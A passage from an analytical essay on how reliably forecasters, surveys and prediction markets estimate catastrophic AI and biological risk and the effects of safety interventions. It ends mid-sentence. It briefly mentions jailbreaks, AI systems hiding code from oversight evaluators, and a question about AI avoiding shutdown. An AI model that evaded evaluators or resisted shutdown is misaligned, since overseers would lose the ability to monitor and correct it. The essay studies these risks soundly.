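When many forecasters give the same round number, a panel can look more precise than it is. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, one reader noted that the 95% confidence intervals around the median estimates of extinction risk were narrow. For superforecasters, the upper end was only twice the lower. Another reader explained that the width depends on how many answers lie close to the median, so if many people round to the same number, the interval can be narrow even when the other answers are scattered over many orders of magnitude. The interval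 shows how precisely the survey estimates the median superforecaster's answer and doesn't measure how close that answer is to the truth.

People who know little about a risk may also avoid very small numbers out of modesty. titotal imagines a friend who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure of anything about them, so the friend gives a 5% chance that Yellowstone will have a giant eruption within 50 years. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes the friend's estimate about 700 times too high. If most people reason this way, their errors will all be in the same direction.

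### Errors in the argument

Some forecasts rest on an explicit calculation, which can contain a mistake that neither the forecaster nor the reader notices. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small risks the chance of such a mistake often matters more than the calculated probability. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

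P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A risk report supplies only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is right. In one example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and that, if it is, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The possibility of a flawed argument then contributes one in a million to the total risk, a thousand times the report's figure.

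Most arguments have more than a one in a thousand chance of containing a flaw. One analysis of retractions implies that 0.1% to 1% of medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*.

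The paper's main case is the safety of particle colliders. Physicists had calculated that the chance of an American collider creating a kind of matter that would consume the Earth was below two in a billion per year of operation. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. The argument had a flaw. It relied partly on the survival of planets and stars under natural cosmic rays, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this after the collider had been running for five years, and their estimate was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

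Errors can lower or raise an estimate, but when the probability is tiny, the upward errors change the average more. titotal extrapolates the historical trend in deaths from terrorist attacks, based on more than 13,000 incidents, to an attack that kills everyone, and gets a 3 in a billion chance of extinction within 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this estimate very seriously, because a slight bend in the trend could make the true figure a thousand times lower. If the true figure were equally likely to be a thousand times lower or a thousand times higher, the average would be about 1.5 in a million, or 500 times the original estimate.

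The effect is usually smaller at the risk level in the running example. Ord and colleagues note that the same kind of correction might move a 10% risk only to 10.001%. The correction becomes important again when the argument is much less reliable than a physicist's calculation, as arguments about future AI surely are. Suppose a forecaster's argument gives a 1% risk but has a 20% chance of being unsound, in which case the risk would be 5%. The overall risk is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%.

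Much of this error disappears when we subtract one probability from another. If the same argument supplies both probabilities, and the intervention does not affect whether the argument is sound, then

Δ = P(A) Δ₁ + P(not A) Δ₂,

where Δ₁ is the effect of the intervention if the argument is right and Δ₂ is its effect if the argument is wrong. Let Δ₁ be −0.1 percentage points, as in the running example, and keep the 20% chance that the argument is unsound. If the intervention would then do nothing, Δ is −0.08 points. The 5% risk no longer matters, because it is there with or without the intervention. A mistake that nearly doubled the level of risk has reduced the estimated effect by only a fifth.

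The sign of an estimated difference in risk is less certain. An estimated risk close to zero can be too low by much more than it can be too high, whereas an estimated difference has room for error in both directions. With the same 20% chance of a flaw, the intervention would do no good on average if it raised the risk by 0.4 points whenever the argument was wrong. For example, a rule that slows down careful AI developers could reduce the risk if they are the main danger, but increase it if they are holding off careless rivals.

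Ord and colleagues answer the objection that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two expected losses balance. This holds only if there is no reason to expect more harm from one choice than from the other. A serious safety intervention is meant to affect the catastrophe, so there usually are such reasons, and someone has to examine them.

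Estimates of very small changes in risk are as unreliable as estimates of very small risks. Suppose an analysis finds that a project lowers the risk by one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis is wrong and the project raises the risk by one in a million, that chance cancels the expected benefit.

A second argument helps only if it could still hold when the first is wrong. The later safety case for the Large Hadron Collider met this condition. It argued that black holes should decay, that stable ones should be unable to lose their electric charge, and that even if both claims were wrong, the survival of dense stars would show that such black holes grow too slowly to matter. By contrast, an argument whose steps must all hold gets weaker with each added step. In 2015, as titotal recounts, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the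 Republican nomination by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won it, and the likely mistake was to treat the stages as independent. A candidate with an 80% chance at each stage, given success in the earlier ones, would have had a 26% chance overall.

### What averaging removes

Averaging many forecasts is the usual remedy for noise, and how well it works depends on how much of the error people share. Suppose that each of k forecasters makes an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum has k terms of σ² and k(k − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

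σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

The first term in the brackets represents the shared error and stays the same as the panel grows, while the second shrinks. The table compares independent errors with errors that have a correlation of 0.3. It uses σ = 1 log unit, which means a typical forecaster is wrong by a factor of about 2.7. The values of σ and the correlation are illustrative.

| Forecasters | Error of the average if ρ = 0 | Error of the average if ρ = 0.3 |
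|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.55 |

If the forecasters' errors were independent, averaging about 700 forecasts would reduce the error to the 0.038 that the running example requires. With a correlation of 0.3, the error never falls below 0.55, about five times the signal of 0.105, however large the panel is. Even an unlimited panel would reach 0.038 only if the correlation were below about 0.0014.

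Real forecasters can come to share an error in many ways. titotal describes how a prominent thinker might guess 5% for a new risk, a few others might anchor on that guess, and everyone else might then take 5% to be the moderate view. The choice of participants can also produce shared errors. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement long concerned with existential risk.

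Forecasters can also share an error because events surprise them all in the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament both underestimated AI progress, so pooling the two groups' forecasts would not have corrected the error.

Disagreement within a panel does not show how large the panel's shared error is. If forecasters' errors have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the expected variance among their answers is σ²(1 − ρ), which excludes the error they share. A panel may agree closely because its members are all right or because they all made the same error, for example after reading the same report.

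The floor of 0.55 is for estimates of the level of risk. If one panel estimates the risk both with and without the intervention, and its shared error multiplies both estimates by the same factor, the error cancels when we take their ratio. If two panels each make one of the estimates and their shared errors are unrelated, both errors remain in the ratio, and its floor is 0.55 × √2, or about 0.78.

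### Two groups, or the same people twice

The choice between these designs greatly affects how large a survey needs to be. In one survey, the middle half of the answers to a question ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, or 5.3 natural-log units. The middle half of a normal distribution spans 1.35 standard deviations, so if the logarithms of the answers are roughly normal, their standard deviation is 5.3/1.35, or about 3.9.

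Now suppose that researchers ask one group for the risk with the intervention and another for the risk without it. To detect a fall of a tenth with 80% power, they need

n per group = 2 × 3.93² × (2.8/0.105)² ≈ 21,800.

That is 43,600 people in all, more than the number of experts on most catastrophic risks. Nearly all of them are needed to average out differences of opinion about the level of risk, which the researchers did not want to measure.

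If each person gives both probabilities, researchers can take the ratio of the two answers and average its logarithm across people. Someone who says 10% and 9% then counts the same as someone who says 0.01% and 0.009%. The number of people required depends only on s, the standard deviation of these log ratios: n = s² × (2.8/0.105)². (Anyone who answers 0% has to be left out or handled separately, since zero has no logarithm.)

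| Design | Standard deviation of the log ratios | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate groups | not applicable | 43,600 |
| Same people, both probabilities | 2 | 2,800 |
| Same people, both probabilities | 1 | 710 |
| Same people, both probabilities | 0.3 | 64 |

The value of 0.3 is illustrative. It would mean that about two-thirds of the people gave a ratio within a factor of 1.35 of the typical one. With answers as scattered as in this example, people's two log estimates would need a correlation of about 0.997. A correlation that high is more plausible than it looks if people settle on one number and then adjust it, but it would be very unlikely if they answered the two questions a month apart and had forgotten their first answer.

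People asked for both probabilities at once can tell that the researchers are interested in the difference, and may lower their second answer slightly because a safety measure is supposed to reduce risk. Asking separate groups avoids that cue but requires about 43,500 more participants.

The paired design can precisely estimate what people believe about the intervention, but those beliefs may be wrong. With 64 people and a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the average log ratio is 0.0375, small enough to detect an average belief that the intervention cuts the risk by a tenth, which is a log ratio of about -0.105. But people can share errors about the effect of an intervention as well as about the level of risk. If their errors about the effect have a correlation of 0.3, the observed standard deviation of 0.3 implies a shared error of about 0.2, nearly twice the size of the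 effect. Asking 6,400 people instead of 64 would reduce the standard error to less than 0.004 but leave the shared error at 0.2.

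## Asking forecasters what an intervention would change

A conditional forecast is the probability someone gives to one event, assuming another event happens. Researchers can estimate Δ by subtracting the forecast assuming no intervention from the forecast assuming the intervention.

Metaculus tried something like this in a workshop with the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on AI risk. About 20 experts and professional forecasters compared possible policies, and five or six of them answered a typical question. Their median probability that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 was 51% or 68%, depending on hardware policy. That 17-point gap is 170 times the gap in the running example.

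Some surveys ask for only one of the two conditional forecasts and calculate the other. In their study of concerned and skeptical forecasters, Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the overall risk, the probability of an event, and the risk if the event happened. If I is the event, the missing forecast follows from

P(C) = P(I) P(C | I) + P(not I) P(C | not I).

In one of their examples, a forecaster puts the overall risk at 20%, the probability of the event at 35%, and the risk if the event happens at 28%. The risk if it does not happen must then be (20% − 0.35 × 28%) / 0.65, or 15.7%.

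This shortcut saves time but magnifies small errors. Suppose a forecaster believes the figures in the running example and thinks the intervention is 80% likely. The overall risk is then 0.92%. If the forecaster rounds this to 0.9%, the calculated risk without the intervention is also 0.9%, so the calculated effect is zero. Rounding to 1% gives a risk of 1.4% without the intervention, which makes the calculated effect five times too large.

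### Biological risk from language models

The largest survey of expert views on whether AI might enable biological attacks used conditional forecasts. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then revised their estimates for 13 scenarios in which large language models (LLMs) had reached a given level of biological skill by early 2026, and for scenarios that added safeguards.

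| Assumption | Median expert's risk for the year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| LLMs match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| LLMs enable half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The last row combines several safeguards. AI companies would not offer their most advanced models for public download and would protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. The law would require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

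According to the median forecasts, the package lowers the risk by 0.85 percentage points in a single year, or about two-thirds. On a log scale this is 1.14 units, 11 times the effect in the running example. If the experts' log ratios had a standard deviation of 1, six experts would be enough to detect a belief in an effect that large. But the package combines several measures across a whole industry. One company that improved its own safeguards would achieve only part of the effect, and the survey does not show how much.

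The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the superforecasters' results were similar to the experts'. This agreement only modestly supports the numbers, because both groups had underestimated LLMs. Most participants did not expect LLMs to match the virologists until after 2030, but the nonprofit SecureBio found in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 already did.

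Individuals disagreed widely about the baseline in a later survey. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists a similar question, which also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was again 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. If the 46 experts in the first study disagreed as much, the 95% confidence interval around their median baseline would run from about 0.07% to 1.2%.

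The second survey also raises doubts about the jump to 1.5%. TIME reported that the first survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, before SecureBio published its result. TIME's headline was that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. If the conditional forecasts had worked as that headline implies, estimates should have risen to about 1.5% once people learned that LLMs had passed the test. But the median baseline in the second survey, which took place after August 2025, was still 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the participants were different and some may not have known about SecureBio's result. The first group may also have raised their estimates both because of the skill itself and because they took the scenario as a sign that AI was advancing years ahead of schedule.

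The second panel forecast the effect of LLM access in a randomised trial, so researchers could check its predictions against the results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran with 153 novices over eight weeks. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use LLMs. Before seeing the results, the panel predicted how many people in each group would complete three laboratory tasks involved in making a virus.

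| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | +8 |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The actual difference was not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show that LLMs hindered anyone. Still, the forecasts show that people with relevant expertise or good track records can greatly overestimate an intervention's effect, even when the outcome is only months away and not especially rare. There is no reason to expect them to do better at estimating a change of a tenth of a point in the risk of a catastrophe.

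After learning the results, 65 members of the panel forecast the risk of an outbreak again. Parry and colleagues found that 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The group's median fell by a third, from 0.3% to 0.2%, although the median change among individual forecasters was zero. A difference between two medians can therefore suggest an effect even when the typical forecaster expects none.

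### Learning that it happened or making it happen

Even a panel that makes no errors can give misleading answers, because the probability of a catastrophe given that an intervention happens, P(C | I), usually differs from its probability if somebody makes the intervention happen, P(C | do(I)). *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* illustrates the difference with vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels die less often, but they also tend to be richer and thinner and to smoke less. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death only a little.

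Safety interventions can have the opposite problem, because people are more likely to adopt them when the danger is greater. Suppose half of possible worlds are dangerous and half are mild, and nobody yet knows which kind we live in. An intervention cuts the risk by a tenth in both kinds of world.

| | Dangerous worlds | Mild worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the intervention | 2% | 0.2% |
| Risk with the intervention | 1.8% | 0.18% |
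| Probability of adopting it | 80% | 20% |

If we learn that the world has adopted the intervention, there is an 80% chance that it is a dangerous one. If we learn that it has not, the chance is 20%. The two conditional forecasts should therefore be

P(C | I) = 0.8 × 1.8% + 0.2 × 0.18% = 1.48%,

P(C | not I) = 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.2% = 0.56%.

Subtracting one conditional forecast from the other suggests that the intervention adds 0.92 percentage points to the risk. But making the intervention happen would leave the chance of being in a dangerous world at 50%. The risk would be 0.99% with the intervention and 1.10% without it, so Δ is −0.11 points. The difference between the conditional forecasts has the wrong sign and is about eight times as large as the true effect.

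Both conditional forecasts are correct, and a forecaster who gave them would earn the best possible expected score. The difference between them combines a fall of 0.16 points among the worlds that adopt the intervention with a gap of 1.08 points that would exist even if the intervention had no effect, and adding more forecasters would not separate the two.

The problem also arises when adoption rates differ by much less than 80% and 20%. If the probability of adoption is 50% + d in dangerous worlds and 50% − d in mild ones, the conditional forecasts differ by −0.11 + 3.42d percentage points, which reaches zero when d is about 0.032. Adoption rates of 53% and 47% can therefore make a useful intervention appear to have almost no effect, and reversing them would make it look about twice as effective as it is.

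One remedy is to ask forecasters about each kind of world separately. The effect is −0.2 points in dangerous worlds and −0.02 in mild ones, and weighting each by 50% gives the correct −0.11. This works only if the descriptions of the worlds cover everything that affects both the risk and the chance of adoption. Another remedy is to ask forecasters to imagine that a lottery unrelated to AI decided whether the intervention went ahead, so that they could infer nothing about the danger from its adoption.

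Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the risk "conditional on this question resolving positively", without using either remedy. They acknowledged that participants could read this as asking about the event's effect or about everything the event would reveal, and concluded from the discussions that most read it the second way. They note that a forecaster might think a set of AI regulations would reduce risk and still expect more risk if the regulations pass.

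The bias can also make an intervention look better than it is. In the same study, the concerned group's median risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 9% if a six-month pause in AI development occurred and 21.75% if it didn't. A six-month delay seems unlikely to more than halve the risk over the rest of the century. The participants gave a pause a 5% chance, and they probably thought that a world that managed to agree on one would also handle AI more carefully in other ways. The skeptics' medians were 0.09% and 0.10%, the same relative reduction as in the running example.

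### Whether a warning shot raises the risk

A warning shot is an incident that reveals a danger without causing the full catastrophe. It might prompt governments to act, which would lower the risk, but it would also be evidence that AI is more dangerous than people thought. Forecasters disagree about which matters more.

In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), five experts concerned about AI estimated how an incident before 2030 would change their probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. In the incident, AI systems deprive many people of basic rights or services, for example by keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. On average, the experts multiplied their probability by 1.9. Applying that multiplier to the wider expert group's average forecast of 17% gives about 32%.

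In the earlier study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants about "escalating warning shots", two incidents in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. Participants made one forecast in about ten minutes and another in about an hour. The table gives each group's median estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| | If the warning shots happen | If they do not |
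|---|---|---|
| Concerned group, ten minutes | 37% | 23% |
| Concerned group, one hour | 17% | 23% |
| Skeptics, ten minutes | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Skeptics, one hour | 1.30% | 0.10% |

The concerned group's forecasts changed direction between the two versions. In the longer exercise, deadly incidents would lower their risk estimate by about a quarter and raise the skeptics' thirteenfold. These figures are imprecise because each group had 11 people. The second column comes from the calculation described earlier rather than from direct answers.

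The two groups could expect society's response to the incidents to reduce the risk by the same proportion and still move their forecasts in opposite directions, because they started with very different beliefs about the danger. The skeptics generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but were willing to change their minds after real demonstrations of danger, so the incidents would teach them a lot. The concerned group already expected AI to be dangerous and would learn more from how society responded.

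A group's average change can come mostly from one forecaster, as it did among the superforecasters in *Conditional Trees*. When asked to suppose that AI systems had deprived people of their rights, one raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10%, while the others on average barely changed theirs. The extreme answer is coherent, because that forecaster gave the incident a 0.5% chance, so half of their original 0.1% came from worlds where it happens.

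Another question in *Conditional Trees* shows the difference between evidence and causation more clearly. It asked forecasters how likely extinction would be if, by 2070, nobody had built an aligned AGI, meaning an AI with broadly human-level abilities that reliably does what people intend. On average, the superforecasters multiplied their estimates of extinction risk by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that they took the absence of an aligned AGI as a sign that no AGI existed. The lower estimates do not imply that blocking alignment research would make the world safer.

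### Betting on the difference

Markets offer another way to collect conditional forecasts. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. A conditional market cancels the trades and returns the money if its condition is not met. With one market for the risk if a law passes and another for the risk if it fails, the difference between the two prices suggests how much the risk differs between the two cases.

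The economist Robin Hanson proposed letting such markets choose policies, a system called futarchy. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes the hope that markets would combine knowledge scattered among many people and so make better decisions than companies or voters. In their talk *Designing Conditional Markets and Futarchy*, kas.eth and Hanson (2024) said that important design questions remained open.

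dynomight points out in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that prices in conditional markets have the same bias as forecasts in surveys. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an example in which Hillary Clinton's election and a nuclear attack on the United States both depend on whether Kim Jong-Un still leads North Korea. The chance that Clinton wins is three in seven, and the chance that she wins and an attack follows is one in seven, so the market price for an attack if Clinton is elected is 33 cents. The price is a correct conditional probability, but Clinton's election does not cause the correlation behind it.

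Prediction markets also work poorly for catastrophes. In the running example, a contract conditional on the intervention should cost 0.9 cents, and one conditional on no intervention should cost 1 cent. An exchange that quotes whole cents would show the same price for both. Even with finer prices, if each fluctuated independently by half a cent, the difference between them would fluctuate by about 0.7 cents, seven times the 0.1-cent effect.

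Traders would have little reason to correct these errors. Someone who sees a contract at 1 cent and knows it is worth 0.9 can sell it for an expected profit of a tenth of a cent. To cover a possible loss, the seller must set aside 99 cents for ten years, which could have earned about 48 cents at 4% interest. An exchange could pay interest on deposits, but buyers still might not be alive or able to collect their winnings after a catastrophe.

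The conditions reduce trading further. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* argues that people are reluctant to trade when the exchange may reverse their bets. It proposes four linked contracts, one for each combination of decision and outcome, which would pay out without reversals. The conditional probability of a good outcome after decision A is then P(good and A) / P(A). These contracts are more useful to hold, but small effects are even harder to see in their prices. If the intervention in the running example is 50% likely, the contracts for a catastrophe with and without it are worth 0.45 and 0.5 cents, a gap of only 0.05 cents.

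Even questions about more likely events can attract few traders. Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment* adapted the warning-shot question from *Conditional Trees* about AI depriving people of their rights. The market page showed five traders, 65 units of play money and a probability of 34%. A market on extinction after such a warning shot would involve a much smaller probability and would probably return most people's stakes.

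Randomising some decisions would remove the bias. A government could announce that it will decide whether to adopt a law by coin toss with 5% probability, and in the usual way otherwise. The conditional contracts would count only if the government tossed the coin. In the example of dangerous and mild worlds, a coin toss would make the law equally likely in either kind of world. The two prices should then be 0.99 and 1.10 cents, and their difference would be the true effect.

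The contracts must be cancelled when the coin does not decide. If a coin settled a tenth of the decisions but the contracts counted for all of them, the probability of adoption would be 77% in dangerous worlds and 23% in mild ones. The law would still appear to raise the risk by 0.81 points, compared with 0.92 without randomisation.

Randomising can add very little risk. If there is a 5% chance that the government decides by coin toss, there is at most a 2.5% chance that the toss changes its choice. If the wrong choice raises risk by 0.1 percentage points, randomising raises expected risk by no more than 0.0025 percentage points. The political difficulty may be much greater, since officials have to promise to obey a coin toss on a matter of public safety, and traders have to believe them.

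Trading also becomes less rewarding, because the bets would not count 95% of the time. A sponsor could make up for this by offering stakes 20 times as large when the bets do count, at roughly the same average cost. Traders would still have to commit their money in advance for a small chance of profit. Even with a perfect lottery, the market would have to distinguish prices that differ by a tenth of a cent.

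The bias also disappears if traders already know everything about the danger that influences the government's decision, because they then learn nothing new about the danger from the decision. This is more plausible when a law is debated publicly than when an AI company acts on secret test results.

### Forecasts from inside AI companies

Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes that a government agency or an outside body build a set of AI forecasters, called evaluators, that can read the confidential code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. Each evaluator would estimate the probability of specific dangerous events over the next one, three, six and 12 months if the company's current plans went ahead. A high enough probability would trigger oversight, most naturally a pause. The pause would end once the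 forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period.

The conditions have to be as precise as those on a commercial prediction market. In Abaluck's example, the condition is that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards. The question is whether an AI-assisted incident kills at least a million people by June 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial contributing cause. The causal requirement excludes disasters that merely happen after the release, but it does not show how many people would have died without GPT-7.

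Million-death disasters are too rare to test anyone's accuracy, so the evaluators would also forecast related events that happen often, such as the release dates of new models, scores on tests of unreleased ones, minor security failures and success at persuading people to do things. Abaluck would also test whether evaluators can predict how much an AI system speeds up the training of other models. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview made one small training program about 52 times faster, compared with four times for a skilled human. Regulators would rely on the evaluators only if they had outperformed superforecasters or prediction markets on such questions.

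In June 2026, Abaluck judged that the best AI forecasters were about as good as the median member of the public and still worse than superforecasters. ForecastBench results a month later suggested that they matched superforecasters, which makes the proposal more practical. Access to internal records should also help, especially with questions about a company's own plans.

Frequent events could reveal large errors in the evaluators' probabilities. If the evaluators gave a 1% probability to each of about 1,000 independent events and the true frequency was 2%, there would be an 80% chance of detecting the error. But distinguishing 1% from 0.9% would take about 75,000 events. Success at predicting release dates also might not carry over to biological attacks at all. Pauses would remove some of the most important evidence, because a forecast conditional on a release never resolves if it is high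 enough to stop that release. The track record would therefore consist mainly of forecasts too low to trigger a pause.

A company or an AI system could also mislead the evaluators by hiding records from them. Abaluck suggests using several different models as evaluators, keeping secret which ones they are, auditing the records and punishing concealment, but doubts that regulators could entirely prevent AI systems from hiding code.

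Abaluck concedes that forecasts of counterfactuals would be more relevant to decisions, because regulators need to know how much each measure would change the risk. But the effect of a measure depends heavily on its details, so the proposal relies on ordinary conditional forecasts, which can indicate that some action is needed but not which action is right. In the GPT-7 example, the missing safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, checking the identity of customers who ask high-risk questions, and limiting access by tier. A company could do each of these well or badly, and each version would need its own forecast.

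## How much an early question can reveal about the final outcome

By 2030, we will know the answers to many questions that bear on the risk of a catastrophe by 2100. An answer that would greatly change a forecaster's estimate of that risk could serve as an early warning or reassurance. Researchers have tried to measure how much forecasters expect to learn from such questions, and for most questions the amount is very small.

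### Measuring what an answer is worth

Let C be the catastrophe and E an earlier event. A forecaster gives C a probability p now and will change it to q after learning whether E happened. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the size of the change:

KL(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

It is zero if the forecast stays the same, and it grows as q moves away from p. It also equals the expected gain in logarithmic score from replacing p with q, if q is right. The value of information of a question is the average divergence over its two possible answers, weighted by how likely each answer is:

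VOI = P(E) × KL(P(C | E), P(C)) + P(not E) × KL(P(C | not E), P(C)).

The most valuable thing a forecaster could learn is the outcome itself. The value of learning it is the entropy of the outcome,

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which measures how uncertain the forecaster is. Entropy is highest when p is 50% and falls to zero when p is 0% or 100%. McCaslin and colleagues divide the value of information by the entropy, which gives the share of the uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. This makes it possible to compare a forecaster who starts at 0.1% with one who starts at 40% and has much more to learn.

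Suppose the risk is 1%, and an early event with a 10% chance of happening would raise it to 5%. The two conditional risks have to average out to 1%, so the risk if the event does not happen is (1% − 0.1 × 5%) / 0.9, or 0.56%. The divergence is 0.0413 if the event happens and 0.0012 if it does not, so

VOI = 0.1 × 0.0413 + 0.9 × 0.0012 = 0.0052.

The entropy of a 1% risk is 0.0560, so learning whether the event happens removes only about 9% of the uncertainty.

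The figure is this low, even though the event multiplies the risk by five, because nine times out of ten the event does not happen and the forecast only falls from 1% to 0.56%. The answer also reduces uncertainty only on average. If the event does happen, the forecaster becomes less certain than before, because a 5% risk has about three and a half times the entropy of a 1% risk.

The next table varies the early event and keeps the present risk at 1%.

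| Chance of the early event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it does not | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.56% | 9.3% |
| 10% | 2% | 0.89% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.51% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.95% | 2.9% |

Asking about an event that would double the risk is worth less than a tenth as much as asking about an equally likely event that would multiply it by five. When an answer moves the forecast only slightly, from p to q, KL(q, p) is close to (q − p)² / [2p(1 − p)], so halving the change cuts the value of the answer to about a quarter.

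### Questions from interviews

McCaslin and colleagues used this measure to look for better questions about AI. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees named events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly raise their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They could win $1,000 if one of their ideas led to a top-rated question. A team of writers turned the ideas into 75 questions with precise conditions.

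Eight superforecasters, whose average estimate of the extinction risk was 0.25%, spent about a minute rating each of the 75 questions. They then spent about 20 minutes per question on 13 of them and on ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, though one forecaster skipped some of these. Eleven experts who were worried about AI rated some of the same questions. The table gives the average share of the maximum value for five of those questions.

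| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills more than a million people, and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat | 6.34% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI deprives many people of rights or services | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| By 2030, specialists agree that extinction-level pathogens are feasible | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2070, nobody has built an aligned AGI | 0.37% | 14.71% |
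| By 2030, AI passes a well-known version of the Turing test (popular platform question) | 0.27% | 0.15% |

Interview questions due to resolve by 2030 averaged about 1.2% of the maximum in the superforecasters' ratings, which leaves almost 99% of the uncertainty in place. That average was nine times the one for popular platform questions due by then (p = .025). For later questions the ratio was 11, but it was not statistically significant (p = .10). The comparison favours the interview questions because the same superforecasters' quick ratings had helped to select the finalists, while the platform questions were included because many people had wanted to forecast them, often out of interest in the questions themselves.

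The highest scores also depend heavily on single forecasters. The 6.34% is an average over seven people, one of whom had a strong opinion that heavily influenced it. The 3.55% depends on the superforecaster who would go from 0.1% to 10%. The question scored 25% of the maximum for that forecaster and averaged about 0.5% for the other seven. After McCaslin and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, no question scored significantly higher than any other.

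The superforecasters' estimates also changed a lot independently of these questions. In a follow-up in early 2024, their average estimate of the extinction risk was 0.94%, nearly four times the previous July's figure. Two people had roughly quadrupled their estimates, perhaps because of the news and perhaps because the exercise made them think through more scenarios. Most of the questions would have changed the average by less than this increase.

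For the experts, the most informative questions were those that would take longest to resolve. Questions due by 2030 averaged 0.63% of the maximum and later ones 5.9%, a statistically significant difference (p = .043) despite the tiny sample. This is unsurprising, since people will know more about how 2100 will turn out in 2070 than in 2030. But an answer that arrives in 2070 can't help someone choose between safety measures today.

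### What two opposing groups hoped to learn

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find evidence that could change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues ran one in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024. It included 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

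By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but their estimates remained far apart. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously that spring, rather than because of anything the skeptics had said.

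The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, which here means questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's estimates of the risk. To find cruxes that would bring the two sides together, Rosenberg and colleagues used a second measure, the value of discrimination. It starts from the disagreement D between two people, which is how much each would gain in logarithmic score by adopting the other's estimate if the other were right. The value of discrimination is the expected fall in D:

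VOD = D now − [P(E) × D if E happens + P(not E) × D if it does not].

Two people may also disagree about P(E), so the researchers used the geometric mean of their odds. A negative result means the answer should increase their disagreement about the final outcome.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the median pair, made up of one person from each side:

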